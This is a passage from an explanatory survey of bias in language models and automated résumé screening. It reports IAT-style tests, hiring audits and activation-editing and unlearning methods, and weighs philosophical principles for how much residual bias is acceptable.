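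They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a test modelled on the IAT. The prompt contains a list of words and two group labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and asks the model to write one of the labels next to each word. Half the words fit a stereotype about group 1 and half fit a stereotype about group 2. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of words from list $j$ that the model gives to group $i$, the score is

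$$\text{bias}=\frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{12}}+\frac{n_{22}}{n_{21}+n_{22}}-1$$

The score is 1 if every choice matches the stereotype, 0 if there is no association, and −1 if every choice contradicts it. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to seven school subjects, five in the humanities, and "boy" next to seven others, five in the sciences. The score for that run is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

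In tests run in spring 2024 with 33,600 prompts, eight language models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four open models based on Llama. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

The score of 1 probably overstates GPT-4's racial bias, because "black" and "white" are also colours, and English links darkness with grief and fear even when race isn't involved. The bias was smaller when the prompts used names of African origin instead of the word "black".

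To see whether the associations matter for decisions, Bai and colleagues had the models write short profiles of two people and assign each person one of two tasks. In one example, Julia and Ben are a married couple who will lead two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for a job as a secretary and White candidates for a job as an executive. The decisions were less biased than the word lists, but again leaned towards the stereotype on 19 of the 21 topics. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word-list prompts.

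When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, each one-point rise in the word score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. But the model's word list was already in its context when it made the decision, so the association may partly reflect consistency with its earlier answers. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their decision tasks closely mirror the word lists. GPT-4 showed less bias when they asked it for a yes or no about one person at a time.

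*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeated the word test with medical stereotypes and some later models. The average score was 0.38, with 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat, 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. So the result does not depend on the original word lists or on one generation of models.

Bai and colleagues don't think a model should necessarily score zero on the test. A model with none of the associations it measures might be unable to recognise a stereotype. They recommend using the test as an early sign of where to look for discrimination, which seems right because word associations and decisions can be only loosely connected.

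### When anti-bias instructions fail

The easiest way to debias a model's decisions is to tell it not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this nearly eliminated gaps between groups in simple hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still works with prompts more like those an employer would write.

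Researchers gave more than 100 real information technology résumés names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, and asked models to decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias statements, which ranged from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph explanation of fair hiring. When nothing else was added to the prompt, the average race gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open models tested.

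They then added a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the average gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 1.9 to 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every prompt still included an anti-bias statement, and with some of these statements the gap reached 15 points.

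Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision reduced bias, but not reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no race gap when it gave reasons, but the gap was about 7 points when the prompt also told it to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks report no measurable bias with reasoning before they added this instruction. That claim is too strong for GPT-4o, which has an average gap of 3.8 points with reasoning in their appendix, and 4.6 with the selective instruction as well.

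Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For one résumé with a military background, the model called the candidate's skills transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams. When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the same background against him and rejected him. Either answer would seem plausible on its own, so the bias shows up only when one compares decisions on matched résumés.

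Wherever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. One possible cause was the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but the gaps stayed about as large when the researchers deleted it, and they did not find the cause.

This is the opposite direction from the decisions in the study by Bai and colleagues, who report similar stereotypes in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model could be more likely to select a Black candidate for an interview when it considers one person at a time, and still give the Black candidate the lower-status job when it divides two jobs between two people. An employer who uses a model for both tasks would need to test both.

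### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models with a method called affine concept editing. It resembles the neutralizing step of hard debiasing, but it applies to every piece of text the model reads, in every layer.

They started with short decision scenarios that a language model had written, in versions that differed in the person's race or gender. For each layer, they calculated the average activation for each group, $m_1$ and $m_0$. They divided the difference between these averages, entry by entry, by the activations' standard deviations $\sigma$, and scaled the result to length 1:

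$$u=\frac{(m_1-m_0)/\sigma}{\|(m_1-m_0)/\sigma\|}$$

Next, they found the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

$$b=\tfrac12\,(m_1\cdot u+m_0\cdot u)$$

When the model reads a new résumé, the edit replaces each activation $x$ with

$$z=x-(x\cdot u-b)\,u$$

Suppose the average activations for White and Black candidates have projections of 101 and 99 on the race direction. The edit sets every activation's projection to the midpoint, 100. Neutralizing would set it to 0, which also removes the difference between the groups but leaves the model with values far from those it normally works with. In early trials, setting the projections to 0 left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

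The full edit subtracts one such term for race and one for gender. Dividing by $\sigma$ generally tilts $u$ away from the line between the two averages, so the averages can still differ afterward, and the edit does not guarantee linear guardedness.

The table gives the race gap in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias statements. Positive gaps favour Black candidates. The last column is the loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also in percentage points.

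| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

The edit also reduced average race gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than 1 when the prompt included details from General Motors and the selective instruction. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps across all their tests were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. This is impressive because the directions came from short artificial scenarios, while the test used real résumés and much longer prompts.

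They also tested the edit on résumés with no name or other clues to race, apart from membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Before the edit, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After it, the models favoured candidates from Georgetown and Emory by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively. The colleges differ in more than race, but an edit built from race alone removed most of the gap, so race probably explains most of it.

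### What the averages leave out

The limit of 2.5 points applies to averages over the four anti-bias statements, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one statement and men by 3.2 points with another, but its average gender gap was below 1 point. An employer would normally use one prompt, so the gap for that prompt matters more than the average. In the college test, the same model favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 4.5 points with one statement.

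Some of this variation is probably chance. Each rate for the open models comes from about 220 decisions, so one changed decision moves it by almost half a point, and many of the remaining gaps amount to one or two decisions. Because the same résumés appear with all four statements, averaging over the statements adds less information than four separate samples would. The large gaps clearly shrank, but the data don't show that any of them is now zero. Whether a gap of 2.5 points would be small enough is a separate question.

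The edit can also change how many people get interviews. In Mistral Small 24B, it closed the gap by lowering the interview rate for Black candidates from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%. In Gemma-3 12B, the rates rose from 58.6% for Black candidates and 48.3% for White candidates to about 67% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes in the overall rate mainly to the correction of bias. That fits the Mistral result, but it doesn't explain why both rates rose in Gemma-3 12B. An employer who wants to interview a fixed number of people would have to adjust the threshold after the edit.

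In their discussion, Karvonen and Marks say their goal is to stop race and gender from influencing decisions such as interview recommendations. They do not claim to have erased these attributes from the models, although their introduction describes internal methods in general as removing a model's ability to represent such attributes. They expect that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving, for example. They report no probe of the edited activations, so the experiment doesn't show how much information about race or gender remains there.

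The evidence has other limits. The prompts described the company at length but said little about the job's requirements, which matter a lot in real screening. The study covered only Black and White candidates, and only men and women. The researchers could not edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because the edit requires access to a model's activations. The companies that run those models could try the edit, but employers who use them over the internet cannot.

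### Why a similar edit did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a related approach in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They studied two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using invented profiles of university and job applicants. Each profile listed a few qualifications and a name suggesting the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

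They measured bias for individual profiles. For each set of qualifications, they collected the model's decisions under names from all four groups, counted each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, and took the standard deviation. The BiasScore is the average of these standard deviations, multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the name never changes the decision and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections.

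Instructions not to discriminate increased the measured bias in Gemma's admissions decisions. Its BiasScore was 13.54 without any instruction and 23.07 when the prompt called discrimination illegal and unethical. Telling Gemma to disregard affirmative action brought the score to zero, but only because the model then rejected every applicant.

To edit the activations, Nguyen and Tan first looked for a part of the representation that carries race. They took the activations for two applicants, $x_s$ and $x_t$, and swapped in a part of the first:

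$$z=(I-P)\,x_t+P\,x_s$$

Here $P$ projects an activation onto a chosen subspace, a set of directions within the full space. Training adjusts the subspace to make the model's decision from $z$ match the one it would give to applicant $t$ with applicant $s$'s name. The best subspace for Gemma's admissions decisions produced a match for 85% of test pairs. To debias the model, they replaced each activation's component in this subspace with the average component over applicants of all four races.

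The table shows the results for Gemma. The last three rows use a subspace trained on admissions profiles written as ordinary sentences.

| Decisions | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Change in acceptance rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.00 |
| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.31 |
| Hiring, admissions subspace | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.25 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.19 |
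| Admissions, race stated in the profile | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.50 |

Averaging reduced the BiasScore by 57% for admissions and 37% for hiring. In admissions, White applicants went from the highest acceptance rate to the lowest (62.0% to 57.5%), and Black applicants went from the lowest to the highest (49.8% to 62.8%). In Llama, the method reduced bias by 32% for admissions but failed for hiring.

The race subspace transferred from admissions to hiring but not to a new layout. When profiles were in a bulleted list, the bias score fell mostly because Gemma accepted only about 4% of applicants instead of 41%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the score fell a lot, but replacing the whole activation with an average worked about as well, so little of that drop was specific to the race subspace.

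Several differences might explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction for race and one for gender, at every position in the text and in every layer. Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, but only at the last position and in one layer. By that point, the model may already have combined race with the qualifications and the form of the question. Nguyen and Tan also trained their subspace based on its effect on yes-or-no answers to one kind of prompt, which could make it specific to that kind of prompt. Karvonen and Marks used the average difference between groups, which doesn't depend on the model's answers. Their models were also several times larger and may represent race more consistently.

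The two studies also measured bias differently. Suppose a model accepts 10 of 100 résumés only with a Black name and another 10 only with a White name. Karvonen and Marks would report a gap of zero, because the two kinds of error cancel. A BiasScore for those two groups would be 10, because the name changed the decision for 20 résumés. Some of the apparent advantage of Karvonen and Marks's edit may come from their choice of measure. They also never tried the layout change that defeated the other method. Running both edits on the same models and prompts, and scoring them both ways, would show which of these differences matters most.

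### Retraining and pruning

Other methods change the model's weights permanently. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents BiasUnlearn, which trains a model to assign lower probability to stereotyped sentences and higher probability to sentences that contradict the stereotype. The training also keeps predictions on unrelated text close to those of the original model.

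The main test of BiasUnlearn was StereoSet, a collection of paired sentences. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 is ideal. BiasUnlearn reduced the overall score from 67.7 to 51.7 in Llama 3 8B and from 65.2 to 49.9 in Mistral 7B, with little loss on StereoSet's measure of language ability. Llama 3 8B's gender score fell from 75.3 to 54.7.

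Debiasing can go too far and reverse a stereotype. BiasEdit, an earlier method in the same comparison, brought Llama 3 8B's race score to 50.5, close to the ideal of 50, but pushed its profession score from 68.4 to 40.3. To prevent this, BiasUnlearn checks each kind of bias during training and swaps the two sets of sentences if the score falls below 50. This worked well on StereoSet, which supplied both the training and test sentences. But on CrowS-Pairs, a similar test with different sentences, Mistral's race score still fell from 54.7 to 47.2.

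*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a fixed collection of stereotyped sentences. The model completes prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and is then trained to make the same predictions for each. In Llama 2, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 60.3 to 54.1 for gender and from 67.6 to 55.6 for race. In BERT, it reached the target of 50.0 for gender but fell slightly below it for race, to 47.5.

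A model can score 50 and still have stereotypes, because it would also get that score if it strongly preferred the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs and the opposite sentence in the rest. These scores also do not measure a model's decisions.

Pruning removes parts of the network instead of retraining it. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) compares a model's activity on pairs of prompts that differ in one demographic attribute, finds the neurons (single units of the network) that respond most differently, and sets their output to zero. Llama 3.2 1B kept 99.49% of its performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge with up to 40 neurons removed.

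But removing these neurons did not consistently reduce bias. The method ranks neurons by how much their response changes, regardless of direction, so it selects some that push the model towards a stereotype and others that push against it. Removing them can therefore raise or lower overall bias, depending on which kind dominates. *Fairness Pruning* presents the work as a way to locate the relevant neurons and proposes separating the two kinds in future. It covers only models with up to 3 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about larger ones.

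### Audits of newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may behave differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They combined 6,006 real US job postings with invented candidates and gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a candidate a phone screening. The prompts contained no anti-bias statement, and the researchers did not edit the models.

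The table shows ten of the models. Positive numbers favour White or male candidates, and negative numbers favour Black or female ones.

| Model | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | −0.61 | Favours women or no clear gap |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01 | Favours women or no clear gap |
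| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Favours women or no clear gap |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear gap) |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Favours women or no clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 (no clear gap) | +0.11 (no clear gap) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured White or male candidates. Among the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates and four showed no clear race gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

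Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to train bias out of their models first reversed it and then brought it closer to zero. The figures fit this explanation, but the study did not compare models before and after this training, and only one of its models dates from 2023. Also, not every model from 2024 favoured Black candidates. Gemma 2B, which was not in this audit, accepted more White than Black applicants in Nguyen and Tan's admissions test.

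Many decisions can also depend on the name even when the overall gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two profiles in a pair different answers in 3,643 cases, or 15% of all pairs, although its overall race gap was only 3 points. Gemma 4 31B did so in 547 cases, about 2%. Some of these differences may reflect reactions to particular names rather than to race, but two people with the same qualifications can still get different answers because of their names.

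GPT-5.4 mini showed near-zero gaps on the task that Gao and colleagues tested, but this may not hold in other settings. The prompts asked for one-word answers, with the model's reasoning switched off. They named the company and the job, but included no text about company culture and no instruction to accept only the strongest candidates. Both additions brought back larger gaps in the models that Karvonen and Marks tested. The audit also doesn't cover any model released after April 2026, so an employer using a newer one would need to test it on the prompts and résumés it will handle.

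## What reasons could justify leaving some bias in place?

Removing the last of a bias can reduce accuracy or create new unfairness, so people who build or use a system often have to decide how much bias to leave. They could use at least five principles, under which a remaining bias is acceptable if nobody can avoid it, if no similarly useful system has less of it, if the system it replaced had more, if it is too small to cause material harm, or if the people it disadvantages accept it.

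A hypothetical case shows where the principles conflict. An employer receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 330 people in each group are qualified. A program turns each résumé into a vector and uses it to decide whom to interview. Version A uses the original vectors, version B uses mildly debiased ones, and version C uses vectors from which a strong erasure method has removed information about sex, along with a lot of useful information. The gap is the difference between men's and women's invitation rates, in percentage points.

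| Version | Accuracy | Gap | Men invited | Women invited | Qualified men invited | Qualified women invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6 | 360 | 300 | 295 | 265 |
| B | 89% | 2 | 340 | 320 | 280 | 270 |
| C | 80% | 0 | 330 | 330 | 230 | 230 |

### No avoidable bias

Applicants don't choose their sex, so it seems unfair to give women a lower chance of an interview just because closing the gap would inconvenience the employer. The strictest principle rules out any bias the employer can avoid, so only version C is acceptable. Kuppler and colleagues defend a similar principle for prediction errors. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) quote them in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* as seeing no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of error than others.

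The main reason to leave some bias in place is to avoid levelling down, which means making one group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a program that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can reclassify borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some point, reclassifying more of them would reduce accuracy too much. If the detection rates still differ, the only way left to equalize them is to reclassify some white patients as low-risk. More white patients then go untreated, without any benefit to Black patients.

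Version C has a similar problem. It invites 35 fewer qualified women and 65 fewer qualified men than version A. It invites more women in total only because it invites 100 unqualified women, compared with 35 in A.

Levelling down is easy to cause by accident. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to equalise two groups is to make some of these decisions more favourable in one group and less favourable in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that part of the equality came from worse results for the better-off group. Developers often report only the gap between groups, which doesn't show whose results got worse.

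The objection is weaker when the good is scarce. Moving from A to B takes 20 invitations from men and gives them to women, which is redistribution rather than levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that levelling down can serve a larger purpose. When a lawsuit challenged same-sex marriage in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled the question, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Jackson, Mississippi, also withdrew a benefit from everyone when it closed its public swimming pools, but it did so to avoid desegregating them, whereas Benton County aimed to extend marriage to everyone.

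Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates that every group must reach, instead of equal rates. On census data, they raised women's rate of positive decisions to the men's level without lowering the men's, but this reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. If the employer required the program to invite at least 80% of the qualified people in each group, versions A and B would pass and C would fail. At 81%, A would fail too, because it invites only 80.3% of qualified women. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and if the number of interviews is fixed, raising one group's rate may mean lowering the other's.

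Whether a bias is avoidable also depends on which methods are permissible. Starting from version B, the employer could close the gap by inviting ten more women and ten fewer men. This would add at most 20 errors among 2,000 applicants, so accuracy would be at least 88%, far above version C's. But the employer would be using applicants' sex to decide whom to invite, which is open to moral and legal objections.

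### A less discriminatory alternative

The second principle accepts a bias only if no similarly useful system has less of it. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that organizations should have a legal duty to search for such alternatives in employment, housing and credit. The moral argument is that if another system would serve the organization equally well, the extra bias achieves nothing that could justify it.

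Such alternatives exist because programs can make the same number of errors about different people. If a program is right about nine people out of ten, there are ten programs with the same accuracy, each wrong about a different person. With thousands of people, there are many more combinations, and some spread the errors more evenly across groups. Developers are unlikely to find these by chance. Black and colleagues cite an experiment in which a search found models within 1% of the original's accuracy but with over 10% less racial disparity. They also describe an independent monitor who found several less discriminatory models for the lender Upstart that performed about as well as its existing one.

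They treat two models as equivalent if their performance differs by no more than $\epsilon$, a limit that depends on what matters in practice. Compared with version A, version B rejects ten more qualified applicants and invites ten more unqualified ones. If the employer would hardly notice the difference, the principle rules out A. It does not require C, which is much less useful than A or B.

Employers may reply that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. In the invented case they need not, because equal numbers of men and women are qualified and a perfect program would have no gap. Suppose instead that 360 men and 300 women were qualified. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate when a conflict begins. They define usefulness as $U=t-cf$, where $t$ is the true-positive rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $c$ the relative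 cost of false positives. If randomized decisions are possible, there is a way to decide that has no gap and is at least as useful, provided the original program's usefulness is no more than

$$U^*=1-\min\!\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{c\,n_0}{n_-}\right](\pi_1-\pi_0)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower share of qualified people, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are those shares, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the total numbers of qualified and unqualified people. With $c=1$, the limit is about 0.955. An employer would reach it by inviting all 660 qualified people and 60 unqualified women. Version A's usefulness is about 0.77, which is below this limit, so a gap isn't mathematically necessary at that level. But the calculation assumes that someone already knows who is qualified, so it doesn't show that a real program could do as well.

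It is also hard to know when to stop searching. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. Getting close to the best alternative is much easier. In one experiment, they retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of census data and chose the version with the smallest gap on separate data. The more versions they tried, the smaller the gap on new data tended to be, with no loss of usefulness.

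Comparing programs only on old data can mislead. A program could memorize the correct answers for one set of applicants and invite everyone in another. It would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to work on new people.

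*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites Creel and Hellman's concern that when equally accurate models disagree about individuals, the choice of model makes those decisions arbitrary. A man whom version A would have invited and version B rejects might reasonably complain. But it is at least as arbitrary to choose A without looking for alternatives, and there is a reason to choose B.

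The more serious weakness is that the principle sets no upper limit on the remaining bias. If an honest search finds nothing better than a 15-point gap, that gap is acceptable under the principle. The principle also takes the employer's idea of a useful program as given, even if the employer's record of who is "qualified" comes from biased managers.

### Less bias than before

Rejecting an imperfect program can leave people with something worse. In the résumé experiment described earlier, a European-American name raised an applicant's chance of an interview offer by 50%. Version A makes men 20% more likely than women to get an interview. If the employer's recruiters were as biased about sex as the employers in that experiment were about race, even Version A would be an improvement.

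That is a good reason to prefer A to the recruiters, but not to prefer it to B. If a program only had to be less biased than the recruiters, almost any program would be acceptable when the recruiters were biased enough. Comparing A with the recruiters also requires evidence about the ones who would otherwise have judged these applicants, and an average from other employers is a weak substitute.

Replacing many recruiters with one program also changes who is affected by errors. Suppose a woman applies to five employers that each invite 32% of women to interview. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. If all five use the same program and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 68%. For men, with an invitation rate of 34%, the figures are about 13% and 66%. The gap between the sexes stays at about two percentage points, but many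 more people of both sexes get no interview.

### Too small to matter

Some gaps are so small that the effort of removing them would do more good elsewhere. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates based on a related idea, that inequality is acceptable as long as every group's results are good enough. Philosophers call the general version of this view sufficientarianism. A limit on the gap between groups doesn't ensure good results, because two groups can meet it with equally bad results.

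But small gaps can add up. Suppose hiring has four stages, and 34% of the remaining men and 32% of the remaining women pass each one, the same rates as in version B. If $p_w$ and $p_m$ are the rates for women and men, a woman's chance of passing $k$ stages is $(p_w/p_m)^k$ times a man's.

| Stages passed | Men left of 10,000 | Women left of 10,000 | Gap, points | Women's chance relative to men's |
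|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 | 3,200 | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1,156 | 1,024 | 1.3 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 393 | 328 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 134 | 105 | 0.3 | 0.78 |

The gap in percentage points shrinks while the relative disadvantage grows. If version A's rates applied at every stage, a woman would be less than half as likely as a man to get a job, yet the final gap would be only 0.9 points. An employer who accepted any gap below two points in job offers would not detect this disadvantage.

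The calculation assumes that the same gap recurs at every stage. If women face a higher standard at the first stage, those who pass may be better qualified on average and do better later, which would offset some of the disadvantage. But if later interviewers trust the program's scores, the disadvantage could grow faster.

If a million women applied to employers using version B, about 20,000 fewer would get interviews than if the program invited women at the men's rate. Each woman's chance falls by only two percentage points, so whether the harm is material depends on whether one considers the risk to each person or the total number of lost interviews.

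### Acceptable to the people who bear it

The people affected by a bias often know best how it harms them, so it seems reasonable to ask them how much is acceptable. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to defending this. It argues that research on bias should centre on the experiences of affected communities, and that those communities should have more power over technology, including over whether to build a system at all. It does not claim that a community's consent makes a bias acceptable.

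Consent is hard to interpret here. An applicant who needs a job can't easily refuse the employer's program. Women may also disagree with one another, and the qualified women whom version B wrongly rejects don't know they're in that group when someone asks their opinion. Qualified men have a stake too, since B invites 15 fewer of them than A does. Consulting affected people is probably more useful for discovering harms than for setting an exact limit.

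Some of those harms would never show up as a gap in decisions. Suppose the program also writes a summary of each résumé and, for the same record, calls men "ambitious" and women "supportive". The summaries would demean women even if the program invited men and women at the same rate. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms like this matter in their own right, because language helps maintain social hierarchies.

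"Language (Technology) is Power" surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that researchers often justified work on stereotypes by pointing to possible later effects, such as unfair résumé screening, without measuring them. About 21% of the papers gave unfair allocation of jobs or other resources as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

Some software, for example, rates tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. This can lead platforms to delete more of these tweets and push people to change how they write. Comparing error rates would detect the unequal deletions, but not the insult of treating a dialect as offensive, which repeats an old prejudice about its speakers. A tolerance of two percentage points can be set for a gap in error rates, but there is no obvious equivalent for that kind of harm.

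### Five verdicts on one screener

| Principle | Acceptable versions | What the employer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidable bias | C | Whether a more accurate version without a gap is possible, and by which methods |
| No less discriminatory alternative | B, if one point of accuracy hardly matters | What the extra errors cost, and whether a reasonable search would find something better than B |
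| Less bias than before | All three if the recruiters' gap is above 6 points; B and C if it is above 2 but no more than 6 | The recruiters' gap for comparable applicants |
| Too small to cause material harm | C, and perhaps B | The number of applicants, the later stages and the cost of a wrong rejection |
| Acceptable to those who bear it | Unknown until someone asks them | Who bears the errors, whether they know the alternatives and whether they can refuse |

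Version B seems the best of the three. It removes most of the gap while losing one point of accuracy, and more qualified women get interviews than with A or C. But the search for alternatives should include a limit on harm, because even if B is the best available program, it could do too much damage when employers use it at several stages. The limit should cover relative chances as well as percentage points.

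### The argument from accuracy

Some people would object that an association isn't a bias if it matches the facts. The gender associations of occupations in word vectors, for example, closely track labour statistics. Ignoring real patterns causes errors, and in medicine, as discussed above, those errors can lead to missed diagnoses.

But a true statistic may be the wrong one for a decision. Suppose 900 women and 100 men apply for nursing jobs, and 300 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified. Women make up 86% of the qualified applicants, yet a male applicant is more likely to be qualified (50% compared with 33%). An association between nursing and women reflects the 86% figure, but the employer needs to know how likely each applicant is to be qualified. Evidence about each applicant's own skills would be even better.

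Knowing a person's sex can sometimes improve a prediction. Employers routinely generalize, for instance when they require a degree, so the objection to using sex can't simply be that it generalizes. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, which depends partly on history and social context. Excluding people by sex can therefore be worse than excluding them for lacking a degree, even if both rules predict equally well.

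In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman argues that accurate data can carry an earlier injustice forward. If past employers refused to promote women, women may now have less management experience, and that experience may predict who will do well. Rejecting women for lacking it would make the earlier injustice worse. Hellman counts this as a reason against rejecting them, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

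In *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, Thomas Kelly explains bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard. This helps explain why people can disagree about the same association. It may be unbiased by the standard of matching employment statistics, but showing that it is accurate doesn't rule out bias in its use, because using it may still depart from the standard of judging applicants on their qualifications.

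Even when sex is removed from the data, other features can stand in for it. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls this the proxy problem in *Algorithmic Bias*, and argues that discouraging the use of such features risks making judgements less accurate. For example, a career break may be relevant to judging someone's recent experience, but it may also be more common among women. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution. Someone has to decide whether the information is relevant enough to justify using it.

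Even a perfectly accurate probability doesn't determine what to do. Hellman, quoted by Mittelstadt and colleagues, points out that "different types of errors have different costs". Doctors may treat a patient for rabies even after a negative test because a missed case is so dangerous. A 90% accuracy figure gives the same weight to rejecting a qualified applicant as to interviewing an unqualified one, which few applicants would accept.

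Parikh and colleagues note that a program whose answer stays the same when only a person's sex is changed can still produce different rates for men and women. Making those rates equal may require treating similar people differently. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to keep relevant information that correlates with sex, but a much weaker reason to use sex as a substitute for that information.

### When partial debiasing works better

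Another reason to stop short of full debiasing is that it may work less well on new people. *Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2020) tested three debiasing methods in nine experiments with different datasets and measures of fairness, and repeated each test on 100 splits of the data into training and test sets. The results varied so much that debiasing sometimes made a classifier less fair on new data. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, partial debiasing gave fairer results on new data than full debiasing.

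One of the methods, reweighing, gives each training example a weight so that the outcome becomes independent of the protected attribute. The partial version mixes that weight with the ordinary weight of 1:

$$w=(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(A=a)}{P(Y=y,\,A=a)}$$

Suppose half of past applicants are women, 30% of all applicants are qualified, and 10% are qualified women. If gender and qualification were independent, 15% would be qualified women. Full reweighing ($\lambda=1$) therefore gives each qualified woman a weight of 1.5, and half-strength reweighing gives her 1.25.

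According to Agrawal and colleagues, partial treatment helps because a fairness constraint adds uncertainty. The program must estimate results for each group separately, and estimates for small groups are noisy. In their formula, a group's contribution to this uncertainty is inversely proportional to its share of the data. Other things being equal, a group that makes up 5% of the data contributes ten times as much as one that makes up half. A strong correction may therefore fit noise in the training data.

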